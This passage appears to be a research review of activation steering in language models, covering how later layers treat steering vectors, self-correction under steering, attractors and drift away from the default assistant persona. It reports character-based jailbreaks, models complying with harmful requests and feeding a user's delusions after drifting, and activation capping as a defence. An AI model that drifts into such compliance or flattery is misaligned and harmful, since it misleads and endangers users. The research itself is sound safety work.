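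A fall in p still doesn't show that the stream returned to its old path, because p doesn't measure differences at right angles to v. If p fell from 10 to 2 while later layers added a difference of 12 at right angles to v, the two streams would end up about 12.2 apart, up from 10 at the start.

The injection's effects spread even as the vector itself faded. In a version of the task with five sentences, the researchers injected a vector at layer 2 and measured how attention from the last token changed. At layer 3, each of the 32 heads increased its attention to the correct sentence more than to any other. The correct answer then built up gradually in the last token's stream. Predictions read directly from that stream were correct 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. If the whole state had returned to its undisturbed course, the model could not have picked out the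 sentence.

The study also attributes the failure of late injections to the decay. This is harder to accept, because a vector injected at layer 20 passes through fewer layers that could erase it than one injected at layer 2. The study's other explanation, that too few layers remain to turn the injection into an answer, is more convincing. The stream also grows across layers, so a vector of fixed length is a smaller share of it at layer 20, which may contribute to the failure.

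### Adding a vector and then subtracting it

If later layers remove a steering vector, the model should stop depending on it beyond some depth. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) looked for that depth by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one.

Researchers tested function vectors, which carry a task such as translating from English to Spanish, on prompts containing ten worked examples followed by a new word. The answers were shuffled among the examples, so the examples no longer showed the task. To build the vector, they averaged the outputs of the most helpful attention heads over prompts with correct examples. Adding it once, at the last token of a shuffled prompt, moved the model back towards the right answer.

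Suppose the layers between the addition and the subtraction remove a fraction r of the vector v and write some new content w in response. The stream before and after the subtraction is then

h + (1 − r)v + w → h − rv + w

where h is the undisturbed stream. If the layers had quickly converted v into a lasting representation of the task, w would keep the effect going after the subtraction.

Shih and colleagues added steering vectors to the stream and then subtracted them at a later block. They tested seven vectors in each of two models, and in all 14 cases an early subtraction eliminated the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only when they waited until blocks 22 to 24 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, or blocks 18 to 25 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The effect still depended on the added vector through most of the model, so the layers had apparently neither erased the vector nor turned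 it into something that could sustain itself.

Shih and colleagues claim only the continued dependence. The result suggests but does not prove that the vector had not been erased. If the layers had removed all of v and moved its effect into another vector w, the subtraction would leave −v in the stream, which might offset w. The vector could also have partly decayed. If it had lost 20% of its size, the subtraction would leave −0.2v, which could be too weak to notice. The test does make it unlikely that a vector which successfully steers a model has already vanished by the middle layers.

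The vectors may have lasted because they were so large. In the two settings that Shih and colleagues studied most closely, the vector was 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the typical difference between the streams for a correct and a shuffled prompt. They scored each intervention against a reference in which they replaced the last token's stream with its counterpart from the correct prompt at every remaining layer.

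| What they did at one layer | Effect in Qwen | Effect in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Added the full-size vector | 54% | 82% |
| Added the vector at the natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Swapped in the stream from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |

(The reference was almost bound to succeed, because its last replacement sets the stream from which the model makes its prediction.)

The bottom row looks like a return to normal. Shih and colleagues set the stream to the value it would have had with a correct prompt, but the later layers still produced an answer suited to the shuffled prompt. A basin could cause this, but so could recomputation, because attention keeps bringing in information from the shuffled examples. It may also be that the last token's stream doesn't contain the task yet at blocks 7 and 8, where they intervened, so the later layers had nothing to undo.

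### A small edit that lasts

A small change doesn't always disappear. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had just written this bit, they altered the small part of the stream that encodes it at layer 12, leaving the visible text unchanged.

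The model then applied the next move to the altered bit. Its next state matched the edit 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% after the same kind of edit in random directions. When the model wrote the following states itself, they stayed consistent with the edit for three more states about 86% of the time in one version, and less often in the other.

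The altered stream contradicted both the token at its own position and the earlier moves, so the later layers had the information needed to restore the original bit, but they mostly didn't restore it. For a steering vector, whether later layers use the direction it lies in may matter more than whether the change is small or abnormal.

### A push that changes direction

An added vector can fade along its original direction and still influence the model if later layers turn it into something else. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) investigated this using vectors trained by reinforcement learning to make a model better at mathematics. They trained each vector separately, at a different layer, and accuracy improved by similar amounts at many layers. One possible explanation was that the model turns a vector added at an early layer into the vector trained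 at a later layer.

Sinii and colleagues measured how steering had shifted each token's stream at every later layer. One layer after the injection in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the shifts at different tokens were still very similar, with cosines of at least 0.8 to the average shift. They then diverged, but the cosine never fell below 0.3 and rose again towards the final layers. The shifts soon became almost orthogonal to the vectors trained at those later layers, so the early vector doesn't turn into the later one.

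The shifts at different tokens pointed in similar directions, so later layers did not simply cancel the added vector and leave only noise. These measurements don't show how large the shifts were or how much of the original vector remains. By the last layer, the average shifts from all the injection layers except the last had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another. The disturbed streams were therefore converging on a shared displacement rather than on the undisturbed path. Some convergence is expected because all the vectors were trained to achieve the same thing.

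A steering vector's effect may also depend on a limited set of connections. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) recovered 85% of the effect of vectors that control refusal from about a tenth of the connections after the steered layer, mainly those into the MLPs and into the values that attention copies between tokens.

These findings are reasonably consistent with the decay in Llama. A vector might stay in the stream through the middle layers and shrink slowly, while successive layers read it and add their own changes. Its projection would then fall, the overall disturbance would change direction, and subtracting the vector early would remove the source of most later changes. Nobody has yet confirmed this by making all three measurements on the same vector.

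### A value the model can work out again

The clearest case of later layers correcting a push comes from masked diffusion language models, which start an answer as a row of blank tokens and fill them in over several passes. Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Clocks* that two such models, LLaDA and Dream, keep an internal estimate of how much of the answer is complete. At every layer, they trained probes, small networks that read this estimate from a single token's stream.

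The vector used to steer the estimate was the difference between the model's average stream at the current stage and at a target stage. As expected, adding it at layer 29 of LLaDA's 32 made the model more confident in its predictions when the vector pushed towards a more complete answer, and less confident when it pushed the other way. In shallow layers, it had little more effect than a random vector of equal length.

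Rulli and colleagues then pushed the estimate at layer 6 and compared the probes' readings with and without the push. The readings were nearly identical by the last few layers, except that a push towards an extreme value, such as a fully completed answer, left a lasting gap.

Recomputation explains this well because the blanks are still in the input, so any later layer could use attention to estimate their share again. Rulli and colleagues conclude that the model does so several times. Counterweights may also play a part. For a given stage, the average signal from attention points in nearly the opposite direction to the one from the MLP, and they suggest that this may help the model correct errors.

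The probes track the estimate rather than the added vector, so some of the vector could remain in a form that later probes don't detect. The correction may fail at extreme values because the vector pushes the stream's state out of a basin, or because the correction has a maximum strength. Researchers could test whether the correction depends on the blanks by stopping later layers from attending to them.

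Most properties that people want to steer in a chatbot are harder to recompute than the number of blanks. If an added vector pushes the output toward Spanish and the prompt asks for English, later layers can recover the language from the prompt. It is less clear what they could use to restore a mood or a writing style.

### Why a strong enough push wins

There is a mathematical limit to how strongly later layers can resist. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the output of a steered model as

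logits = W · Norm(h + αv + B(α))

Here h is the stream at the steered layer, αv is the added vector, and B(α) is the sum of everything the later blocks write. The skip connections carry αv to the end. Each later block reads a normalised copy of the stream, which has a standard size however long the stream becomes, so the size of what each block can write is limited. The length of B(α) therefore stays below a fixed bound as αv grows without limit.

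Suppose the later blocks' combined writes can have a length of at most 300. In principle, they could completely cancel an added vector of length 200, but at least 2,700 of a vector of length 3,000 would remain even if every block wrote directly against it.

The fraction of an added vector that a block removes starts to fall well before the block's output reaches its maximum. In a simple example, the stream has length 100, the added vector is at right angles to it, and a block writes against that vector in proportion to the vector's share of the normalised copy of the stream, up to 30 units.

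| Length of the push | Its share of the normalised copy | Amount removed | Fraction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 3 | 30% |
| 50 | 0.45 | 13 | 27% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 21 | 21% |
| 200 | 0.89 | 27 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 30 | 3% |

The correction looks proportional for small pushes and levels off for large ones. This may be why Patrawala and colleagues measured weaker opposition at high strengths, and why LLaDA failed to correct extreme pushes. It also means that a large enough push can overcome any basin in a model of this design, so a limit to resistance doesn't by itself favour basins over counterweights.

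As α grows, the added vector dominates the stream and the logits approach W · Norm(v), which doesn't depend on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues confirmed the general pattern in experiments on eleven models. At very high strength, a vector for "evil" made words like "horrifying" and "murderous" the most likely next tokens, and one for "joy" did the same for "happiness" and "laughter", whatever the prompt. Useful steering strengths are high enough to have a visible effect but low enough that the prompt still influences the output.

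Most of their theory concerns a simplified model with no layers after the steered one, where the logits change in direct proportion to α. Even so, the probability of the steered concept follows an S-shaped curve. Suppose a wanted token starts 6 logits behind its only competitor and gains 2 for each unit of α. Its probability goes from 0.2% to 2%, 12%, 50% and 88% as α rises from 0 to 4. The vector seems to do nothing and then suddenly work, even though there are no later layers to resist it. A threshold in a model's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that later layers cancelled the vector below that threshold.

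### When steering fails through amplification

A steering vector can also fail because later layers amplify the wrong part of it. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, studied vectors built from differences of means, which are known to push behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. They defined a loss that is low when the model gives a high probability to a token that signals the wanted behaviour. Then they calculated how sharply this loss curves as the steering vector changes in each direction. The main part of that curvature is

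α² · average of GᵀCG

where G is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the logits and C is a matrix that depends on the model's current predictions. The curvature is large in directions that the later layers turn into large changes in the logits. Azizi and colleagues call these directions sharp, and argue that their effects vary erratically from one input to another.

The experiments covered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four behaviours, at three layers each, which makes 36 conditions. The 15 sharpest directions held only 1% to 5% of the steering vector's squared length. Even a component this small can become longer than the rest of the vector. For example, if it makes up 2.6% of the squared length of a vector of length 10, it is 1.6 units long and the rest is 9.9. If later layers multiply the sharp part by 20 and the rest by 2, their lengths become 32 and about 20.

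When Azizi and colleagues steered with the sharp part alone, it favoured the opposite of the intended behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs across the 36 conditions. The lower rates mean little, because random directions also failed in this way on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions. The high rates are more striking, especially for refusal in Llama, where the sharp part failed on every input at all three layers.

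Removing the sharp part gives better evidence that it causes the trouble. Without that part, the vector did better than the original in all 25 comparisons of longer generated text. Qwen refused 78% of harmful requests without steering. A vector intended to increase refusals lowered the rate to 36–44% at the layers tested, but the same vector without its sharp part raised it to 88–98%. Almost all of the vector could therefore increase refusals, and the later layers had not cancelled it.

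Qwen's refusals alone don't show whether later layers are cancelling the vector or amplifying it. Comparing the steered and unsteered streams at each layer would help, since cancellation brings them closer together and amplification drives them further apart. Without that comparison, someone might read the refusals as resistance to steering and try a stronger vector. This could help against cancellation, because the layers' response has a limit, but it would also strengthen the sharp part.

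## Why do models return to the task while steering is still on?

Steering sometimes works at first and then stops working partway through an answer, even though the researchers keep adding the vector. McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. In the probability example, Llama-3.3-70B first told the user to stand with feet together and count how often they felt a "ting" or a "zap", then corrected itself.

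To measure how often this happens, they gave five models 38 everyday requests, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or solve a quadratic equation, and steered each answer with an SAE latent unrelated to the request. For each request, they excluded the 100 latents most active in the model's normal answer. Where latents had labels, they also excluded the more abstract ones, because it is hard to tell whether an answer has drifted towards a concept like diplomatic refusal. They drew at random from the remaining latents, which were about half of the total.

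Weak steering has no visible effect and strong steering produces gibberish, so the strength was set separately for each latent, with a target average score of 30 out of 100 on first attempts.

Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each answer into attempts, counting a new one wherever the steered model explicitly began again with words like "Wait, that's not right". It scored each attempt on how well it answered the request and avoided the steered topic. An answer counts as resistance if it contains multiple attempts and improves on the first. In the probability example, the two attempts scored 0 and 75.

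| Model and condition | Answers with several attempts | Answers that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, steered | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Same, told to get back on track if it strays | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Same, with 26 selected latents held at zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Same, with 26 random latents held at zero | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Four smaller Llama and Gemma models, steered | 1.2% or less | below 1% |

Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 answers. The behaviour doesn't depend on SAE directions. When McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B with vectors made from the titles of random Wikipedia articles, 3.6% of answers recovered.

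The gap between the models may come from size, architecture or training, and one large model isn't enough to tell these apart. The 3.8% also depends on the set-up. It fell to at most 1% when every latent had the same strength, and it excludes answers that returned to the topic without an explicit restart. McKenzie and colleagues tried to count these silent recoveries with a second judge, but the answers it rated at least 8 out of 10 for recovery averaged only 3.3 from a human rater.

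### What changes partway through an answer

A pull across layers can't produce this delayed return by itself, because the steering vector is added with equal strength at every token. If later layers removed 60% of it at the tenth token, they should remove about 60% at the two-hundredth, unless something else had changed. The answer would be less off-topic from the beginning, but it wouldn't suddenly return to the task. Strong cancellation also seems unlikely for vectors that successfully steer a model, since Shih and colleagues found that the effects of such vectors depended on the added vector until late in the network.

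The context does change as the model writes. Suppose the model must choose between an on-topic word and an off-topic one, and what remains of the vector favours the off-topic word by 3 logits. If the rest of the context favours the on-topic word by 1 logit, that word has a 12% chance. After an apology and a sentence about probability, the context might favour it by 4 logits, which would raise its chance to 73% with the same steering. If the later layers cancelled a third of the vector, the two chances would be 27% and 88%. Contraction across layers could therefore make a recovery more likely, but it wouldn't explain why the model returns to the task partway through its response.

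McKenzie and colleagues tested the role of the text by giving Llama-3.3-70B the openings of off-topic answers from steered runs, presented as its own, and letting it continue without steering. The model restarted in 7% of cases after an opening of 500 characters and in 11% to 14% after longer ones, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. With steering on throughout, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of its answers to the same requests, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

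So off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, and steering appears to hinder recovery more than prompt it. The 2% to 3% is somewhat too low for a fair comparison, because the experiment required long off-topic answers, which excluded requests where the steered model had corrected itself early. But the rates after longer openings still exceed the 7.4% from the main experiment.

The low rate of recovery reveals little about the strength of any resistance, because in the same test the model made no explicit restart in at least 86% of cases even with no vector. In those cases, it either stayed on the wrong topic or changed back without saying so.

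### Staying on topic afterwards

Once the model has restarted its answer, its own on-topic words could keep it on topic. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took 447 answers in which Llama-3.3-70B had recovered. They compared the text after each correction with what the steered model wrote when given an on-topic opening of matching length.

| What came before the scored text | Average score |
|---|---|
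| Nothing | 8.7 |
| A supplied on-topic opening | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

On-topic words clearly help the model stay on topic, but it did better after its own correction. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that ordinary text continuation can't fully explain this behavior.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because all 447 answers were selected for having succeeded. Suppose a steered model with an on-topic opening scores 60 half the time and 0 the other half. New continuations would average 30, while a set of only the successful ones would average 60, even if nothing inside the model differed. A fairer test would be to generate several new continuations from the point just after each correction and average all their scores. The model's own correction may also help because it states that the earlier text was wrong, which a supplied opening might not do.

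### A learned habit or an internal check?

Models could have learned to restart by training on text in which people correct themselves. Consistent with this, telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the topic if it noticed itself straying made it restart about four times as often, while the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed at about half.

Training can also teach a model to return to the task. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on invented self-corrections, such as an explanation of how to add fractions that switches to Roman aqueducts and then starts again. They trained the model only on the text from the correction onwards, so that it wouldn't learn to go off topic. The more of these examples the training data contained, the more often the model restarted under steering. The rate of successful recovery rose from 0.4% to 18.3%, according to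 their project page. The paper attributes the increase entirely to more frequent restarts, because each restart was no more likely to succeed than before.

They suggest that real self-monitoring may need more than imitation. But they point out that the steering vector stays active after a restart and may interfere just as much regardless of what the model has learned. Either way, a model can learn to restart under steering from examples that contain no steering.

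The 26 latents in the table are the evidence for an internal check. McKenzie and colleagues found them by pairing the model's normal answers with the wrong requests and looking for latents whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs. Holding these latents at zero reduced restarts by a quarter and left the scores of first attempts almost unchanged. Doing the same to random latents with similar activity had no such effect, so these 26 contribute to restarting.

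What these latents detect is much less clear. Only about half were more active on mismatched pairs. The strongest include latents labelled for transitions into technical definitions and for acknowledgements sections in academic writing, which don't sound like error detectors. On 20 new requests, removing the latents that favoured mismatched text reduced recoveries about as much as removing the others. The counts are small, though, with 12 recoveries in the intact model and 7 to 9 after the various removals.

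The timing of the latents' activity also doesn't show whether they lead to recovery. In the off-topic part of 146 recovered answers, the latents were 4.4 times as active as in 50 answers that were on topic from the start, but any latent that responds to off-topic text would show this difference. Comparing recovered answers with off-topic answers that never recovered would be a better test.

The paper's interpretation changed between versions. The February 2026 preprint called the latents "off-topic detectors", presented the ablation as evidence of dedicated consistency-checking circuits, and said that deviation from expected activation patterns triggers the correction. The version accepted at ICML adds the experiments with supplied openings, the new requests and the Wikipedia vectors. It calls the latents "self-correction-associated" and does not claim a cleanly characterised detection circuit.

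An internal check and a learned habit could both explain the return to the task, since the model may use the check to carry out the habit. The attractor proposal depends on whether the check responds to the disturbed activations or to the text they produce. Models also restart without steering, which suggests that the check responds to the text. Detecting the steering vector itself may still contribute a little, because steering also interferes with recovery and could hide a small effect.

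### Attractors in a loop without real tokens

If recovery depends on the text the model has already generated, the attractor proposal might apply to the loop in which each token becomes part of the next input. On-topic and off-topic text could each be self-sustaining, with a boundary between them. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studied a simplified version of this loop, mostly in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters.

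Instead of the embedding of a single chosen token, Jones fed back the average embedding, weighted by the model's probabilities:

F(x) = p₁(x)e₁ + p₂(x)e₂ + …

Here x is the vector the model has just read, e₁, e₂ and so on are the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and p₁(x), p₂(x) and so on are their probabilities. If one token has a probability of 70% and another 30%, the next input is 0.7 times the first embedding plus 0.3 times the second. Jones kept the prompt fixed and let each new vector replace the last, so the context never grew. The same map therefore acts on a state of 896 numbers at every step, and the textbook definition of an attractor applies.

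Jones also steered the model at layer 12 of 24, with a vector that separates philosophical sentences from mundane ones. Depending on the vector's strength and the temperature (which controls how even the probabilities are), the loop either settled into repeating text or wandered chaotically. At some settings, two different repeating texts were stable. With a vector about 6.5% as long as a typical residual stream vector and a temperature of about 0.71, one starting point led to "is it is it" and another to "The existence" on line after line. Jones proved, with computer assistance, that both cycles exist and attract nearby states. In a simulated region of 49,152 settings, cycles of both families were present at about a fifth.

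A token loop can have several attractors under one constant push. It can also have an attractor across passes even if every forward pass amplifies some disturbances, so finding amplification in a single pass doesn't rule one out. In one of Jones's eight-step loops, each step stretched some small disturbance, by factors of 1.2 to 21. Every small disturbance still shrank over the full eight steps, because later steps squeezed the directions that earlier steps had stretched.

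Coexisting attractors don't by themselves explain a recovery, since a loop that has settled into one of them stays there. A delayed change can happen near a setting where an attractor has just disappeared. A little beyond the steering strength at which the "is it" loop vanishes, the model keeps almost repeating it for a while and then leaves, with no change in the push. The passage took 144 repetitions when the strength was 0.000003 beyond that point and 14 when it was 0.0001 beyond. (A strength of 1 adds a vector as long as a typical stream.)

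This resembles a mid-answer recovery, but it requires a very precise strength and mostly disappears under random sampling. At the smallest distance Jones tested, the nearly repeating stretches lasted 120 steps on average. Their length fell to about 8 steps when Jones fed back the average of eight sampled tokens instead of the full average, and they became rare with single sampled tokens.

Jones treats ordinary generation as a different system, which feeds back one real token at a time and keeps all the earlier ones. A longer memory may make stable loops less common. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model received its last 8 or 16 averaged vectors as input, it was chaotic at more than four in five of the temperatures tested, compared with one in three when it received only the last vector.

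There is some evidence of attractors in real sampled text, but it concerns conversation turns. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had two copies of the same model debate topics for 20 turns and turned each reply into a vector that represents its meaning. In the plots, each model's debates drift towards a different region, and repeated runs end in similar places.

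Ko and Geiping's score for how separate the regions are is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by one model's own spread. That average is the sum of both models' spreads and the squared distance between their centres, so the score is above 1 even when the centres coincide. Two models with identical regions would score 2, and four of the eight scores Ko and Geiping report are below 2. They also didn't push a settled debate out of its region to see whether it returned.

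### Is a wrong answer harder to leave than a right one?

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) argues that false answers in ordinary generation are attractors that are easy for a model to enter and hard to leave. The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and prompts that it completes correctly only some of the time. For example, it might continue "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with "Naypyidaw", which is correct, or "Yangon", the former capital.

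Akarlar generated 20 answers to each of 61 prompts and found 27 prompts with at least two right and two wrong answers. For eight of these prompts, Akarlar copied the residual stream from a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse, at one layer and one generated token. At the most effective layer, copying from a wrong answer made a right answer wrong in 87.5% of trials, while copying from a right answer corrected a wrong one in 33.3%. Akarlar takes this difference as a sign of a deep basin around the false answer.

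A simpler explanation is that any interference makes the model sample a new answer. If a model usually gets a question wrong, resampling will turn most right answers wrong and correct few of the wrong ones, whatever the researcher copies in. Without any interference, new answers to these prompts were right only 10.4% of the time.

Akarlar's results for all 28 layers allow a check. Averaging them gives the final outcomes in each direction, with 672 trials per row.

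| Original answer | Copied activation | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | From a right answer | 16% | 67% | 17% |
| Right | From a wrong answer | 15% | 68% | 17% |

The two rows are nearly the same, so it made almost no difference whether the original answer was right or wrong, or which kind of activation Akarlar copied in. We would expect this if the model were drawing a new answer each time. If right and wrong answers each had a basin that held them in place, the original answer should have mattered. One dominant basin for wrong answers could also make the rows nearly equal, but so could a model that gets these questions wrong most of the time.

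The headline figures, 33% of wrong answers rescued and 87.5% of right answers spoiled, are each the highest among 28 layers, with 24 trials per layer. If every layer's true rates were 16% for rescuing and 68% for spoiling, chance alone would still produce a maximum at least that high about half the time in each direction.

Akarlar ran controls only for rescuing wrong answers. Copying in activations from unrelated right answers, or from other wrong answers to the same prompt, led to a right answer in 12.5% of trials. Akarlar did not test copying an activation from one right answer into another right answer to the same prompt. If that also spoiled about two-thirds of the right answers, the content of the wrong activation would not be responsible for the damage.

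Akarlar also reports that rescue takes sustained intervention. Copying activations at one token rescued 3 of 24 wrong answers (12.5%), while copying them at four tokens in a row rescued 8 of 24 (33.3%). But other runs of the one-token version at the same layer rescued 20.8% and 29.2%, so the apparent benefit of copying at more tokens may be noise.

In a preliminary experiment, Akarlar removed a direction associated with false answers from the stream during generation, and the signal returned within two or three steps. A basin of attraction could have restored it, but the model could also have recomputed it from the prompt and from words it had already written, such as "Yangon", which remain available to every later forward pass.

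## Is the default persona an attractor?

In a long conversation, a chat model can drift away from its default persona, the helpful assistant, and sometimes come back to it. If that persona is an attractor, a model pushed away from it should return once the push stops. To test this, researchers have to push the model in several directions, remove each push, and measure how quickly the model returns without being told to. They need several directions because a return from one might depend on something specific to that push, and they can't ask the model to return because it would then only be following an instruction. The mid-answer recoveries that McKenzie and colleagues recorded don't meet this standard because they happened while the push was still active.

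A simple formula shows why the release matters. Let x be the model's distance from its default, and suppose that each turn changes it like this:

x → (1 − k)x + u

Here u is the push from that turn and k is the fraction of the distance the model recovers. If the push continues, x settles at u/k. A lasting distance of 2 could therefore come from a push of 1 against a strong pull (k = 0.5) or a push of 0.1 against a weak one (k = 0.05). Five turns after the push stops, the distance is about 0.06 with the strong pull and about 1.5 with the weak one.

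So persistent drift counts against a strongly attracting default only if the push away from it has ended or was weak to begin with. This is hard to judge in conversations because old messages stay in the context, so a user's request at turn 3 is still part of the model's input at turn 30.

### Measuring distance from the assistant

Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis, their scale for this distance, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They started with 275 characters, such as a gamer and an oracle, each with five system prompts. Every character answered the same 240 questions, and another language model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all.

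For each character with at least ten answers in role, they averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over all the tokens of those answers. They did the same for the default assistant, using answers given with no system prompt or with one such as "Respond as yourself". The axis is the default assistant's average minus the average over the fully played characters.

Any two averages have a difference, so this subtraction alone doesn't show that the direction is special. The principal components of the character vectors are better evidence because they are calculated without the default assistant. The first component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the axis at the middle layer of each model. It runs from characters like bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, and the default assistant lies almost at the consultants' end. On the other leading components, the assistant lies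 well inside the range of characters.

The default persona sits near the assistant end of the axis, which limits what the axis can show about an attractor. Almost every departure it registers is in the same direction, away from that end. Even if the model returned along the axis, it might not have recovered in the other directions in which characters differ.

Steering along the axis changes which character the model plays. Lu and colleagues assigned models 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. The models usually adopt these roles while still describing themselves as AI. But when Qwen was given the debugger role and steered away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose.

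Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced the success rate of jailbreaks that try to get around a model's safety training by assigning it a character who would help with something harmful. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions came without a character. With steering, the models in most cases answered with a harmless alternative instead of refusing.

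Lu and colleagues also added the direction to base models, which have learned to continue text but have not had chat training. The models then more often completed phrases like "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would. Chat training therefore seems to have built the assistant partly from helpful human characters that the model could already imitate.

### Which conversations keep the default in place

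Lu and colleagues tracked the persona over conversations of up to 15 turns, with three frontier models acting as users. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas and gave the model under study no system prompt. The model stayed within its usual range when the user wanted help with code or writing. It moved far from the assistant persona in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user.

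Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the models near their default. Emotional disclosures, requests for a particular literary voice and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved them away from it. Lu and colleagues used the meaning of the user's latest message to predict the next reply's position on the axis. It explained 53% to 77% of the variance in that position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

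If the latest message determines the model's persona, an attractor would explain little. The next request for a checklist would put the model back at its default immediately, with no gradual return to measure. But a message about despair usually follows others like it, so the latest message also carries information about the whole conversation. Researchers would need to send the same message after different conversations to separate its effect from that of the earlier messages.

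Lu and colleagues do describe one case as showing an "Assistant attractor". A user told Qwen to play a broker who arranges insider trading, and Qwen's position on the axis dropped. It fell again when the user asked about the broker's background, and rose when the user asked how a hobby trader should do research. After Qwen had given several such explanations, its position was back in the assistant's range. Qwen then refused a request about fake passports in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered earlier harmful questions.

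The model returned to the assistant persona while the jailbreak was still in the context. But the requests for explanations pushed it in that direction, as similar requests do in other conversations. The result also comes from one conversation with one starting persona.

In other conversations, the model didn't return to the assistant persona. One user came to believe that they were developing a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind" and stayed far from the assistant persona. The user kept pushing, so this doesn't rule out a pull toward the default. But users in these conversations weren't using jailbreaks. If ordinary emotional talk can keep a model away from its default for many turns, any pull is weak compared with the influence of the text. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only loosely tethers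 models to the assistant persona.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues instead that the assistant persona is a basin because models leave it only under conversational pressure, never spontaneously. It also proposes a second basin for an "evil" persona, from which it is hard to steer a model back. But the lack of spontaneous drift doesn't show that the assistant persona is a basin, since a model could also stay in a persona simply because nothing pushes it out. In a basin, the model would also return to the persona after the pressure stops.

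### Activation capping

Drift matters for safety because models further from the assistant are more likely to comply with harmful requests. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in one turn and a harmful request in the next, its position in the first turn correlated moderately with how often it complied. Their remedy, activation capping, sets a floor under the stream's position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

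Here h is the residual stream, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the stream's position along it, and τ is the floor. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. Ordinary steering adds the same vector whether or not the model has drifted.

The floor that worked best was close to the default assistant's average, so capping probably alters many activations in ordinary answers too. Lu and colleagues capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, because they saw useful effects only when they capped several layers at once. Later layers may restore the other persona from the conversation after a correction at one layer. The persona may also depend on signals that one layer's position on the axis doesn't capture.

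At the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose these settings by comparing many on the same tests, so on new prompts capping might prevent fewer harmful answers or lower performance. None of the four tests covers fiction or harmless role-play, where a floor on the assistant direction seems most likely to do damage.

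When the conversation about AI sentience was replayed with capping on, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions. This shows that holding the residual stream in place can stabilise behaviour. But capping is an external intervention. If the default persona were an attractor, the model's own dynamics would supply the restoring force, and in this conversation they did not.

### Drift in long coding sessions

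In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked the same questions after different conversation histories. Their main history was a real session of 1,242 user turns in which Claude worked as a coding agent. They copied the context at 12 points, added a question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" to the copy, and then discarded it so that the questions couldn't affect the session. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure.

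Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like a standard assistant. An answer that disclaimed any preference scored high, and one that declared a love of Python scored low. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session. Of the 23 models tested, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Among models tested at all 12 points, Claude Haiku 4.5 and one of Nvidia's Nemotron models had the largest gap, at 0.83. Cohere's Command R7B had the lowest, at −0.15, meaning it sounded more like an assistant after the real session than after filler.

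Neither a model's developer nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the size of the gap. Claude Opus 4.1 hardly drifted, while Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 in a September 2026 extension. OpenAI's GPT-6 had almost none. The change mainly affected tone and stated preferences, and models still answered questions like "Who are you?" much as usual. Because every model read a transcript written by Claude, the results don't show how far most of them would drift after their own work.

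The drift appeared early and persisted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a gap of 0.68 after one step of the agent's work, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the same gap between steps 5 and 25. Across 57 sessions, the gap was only about 0.04 smaller in the last third of a session than in the first. If the default persona was pulling the model back at a noticeable rate, the work must have been pushing it away about as fast to keep the gap this steady.

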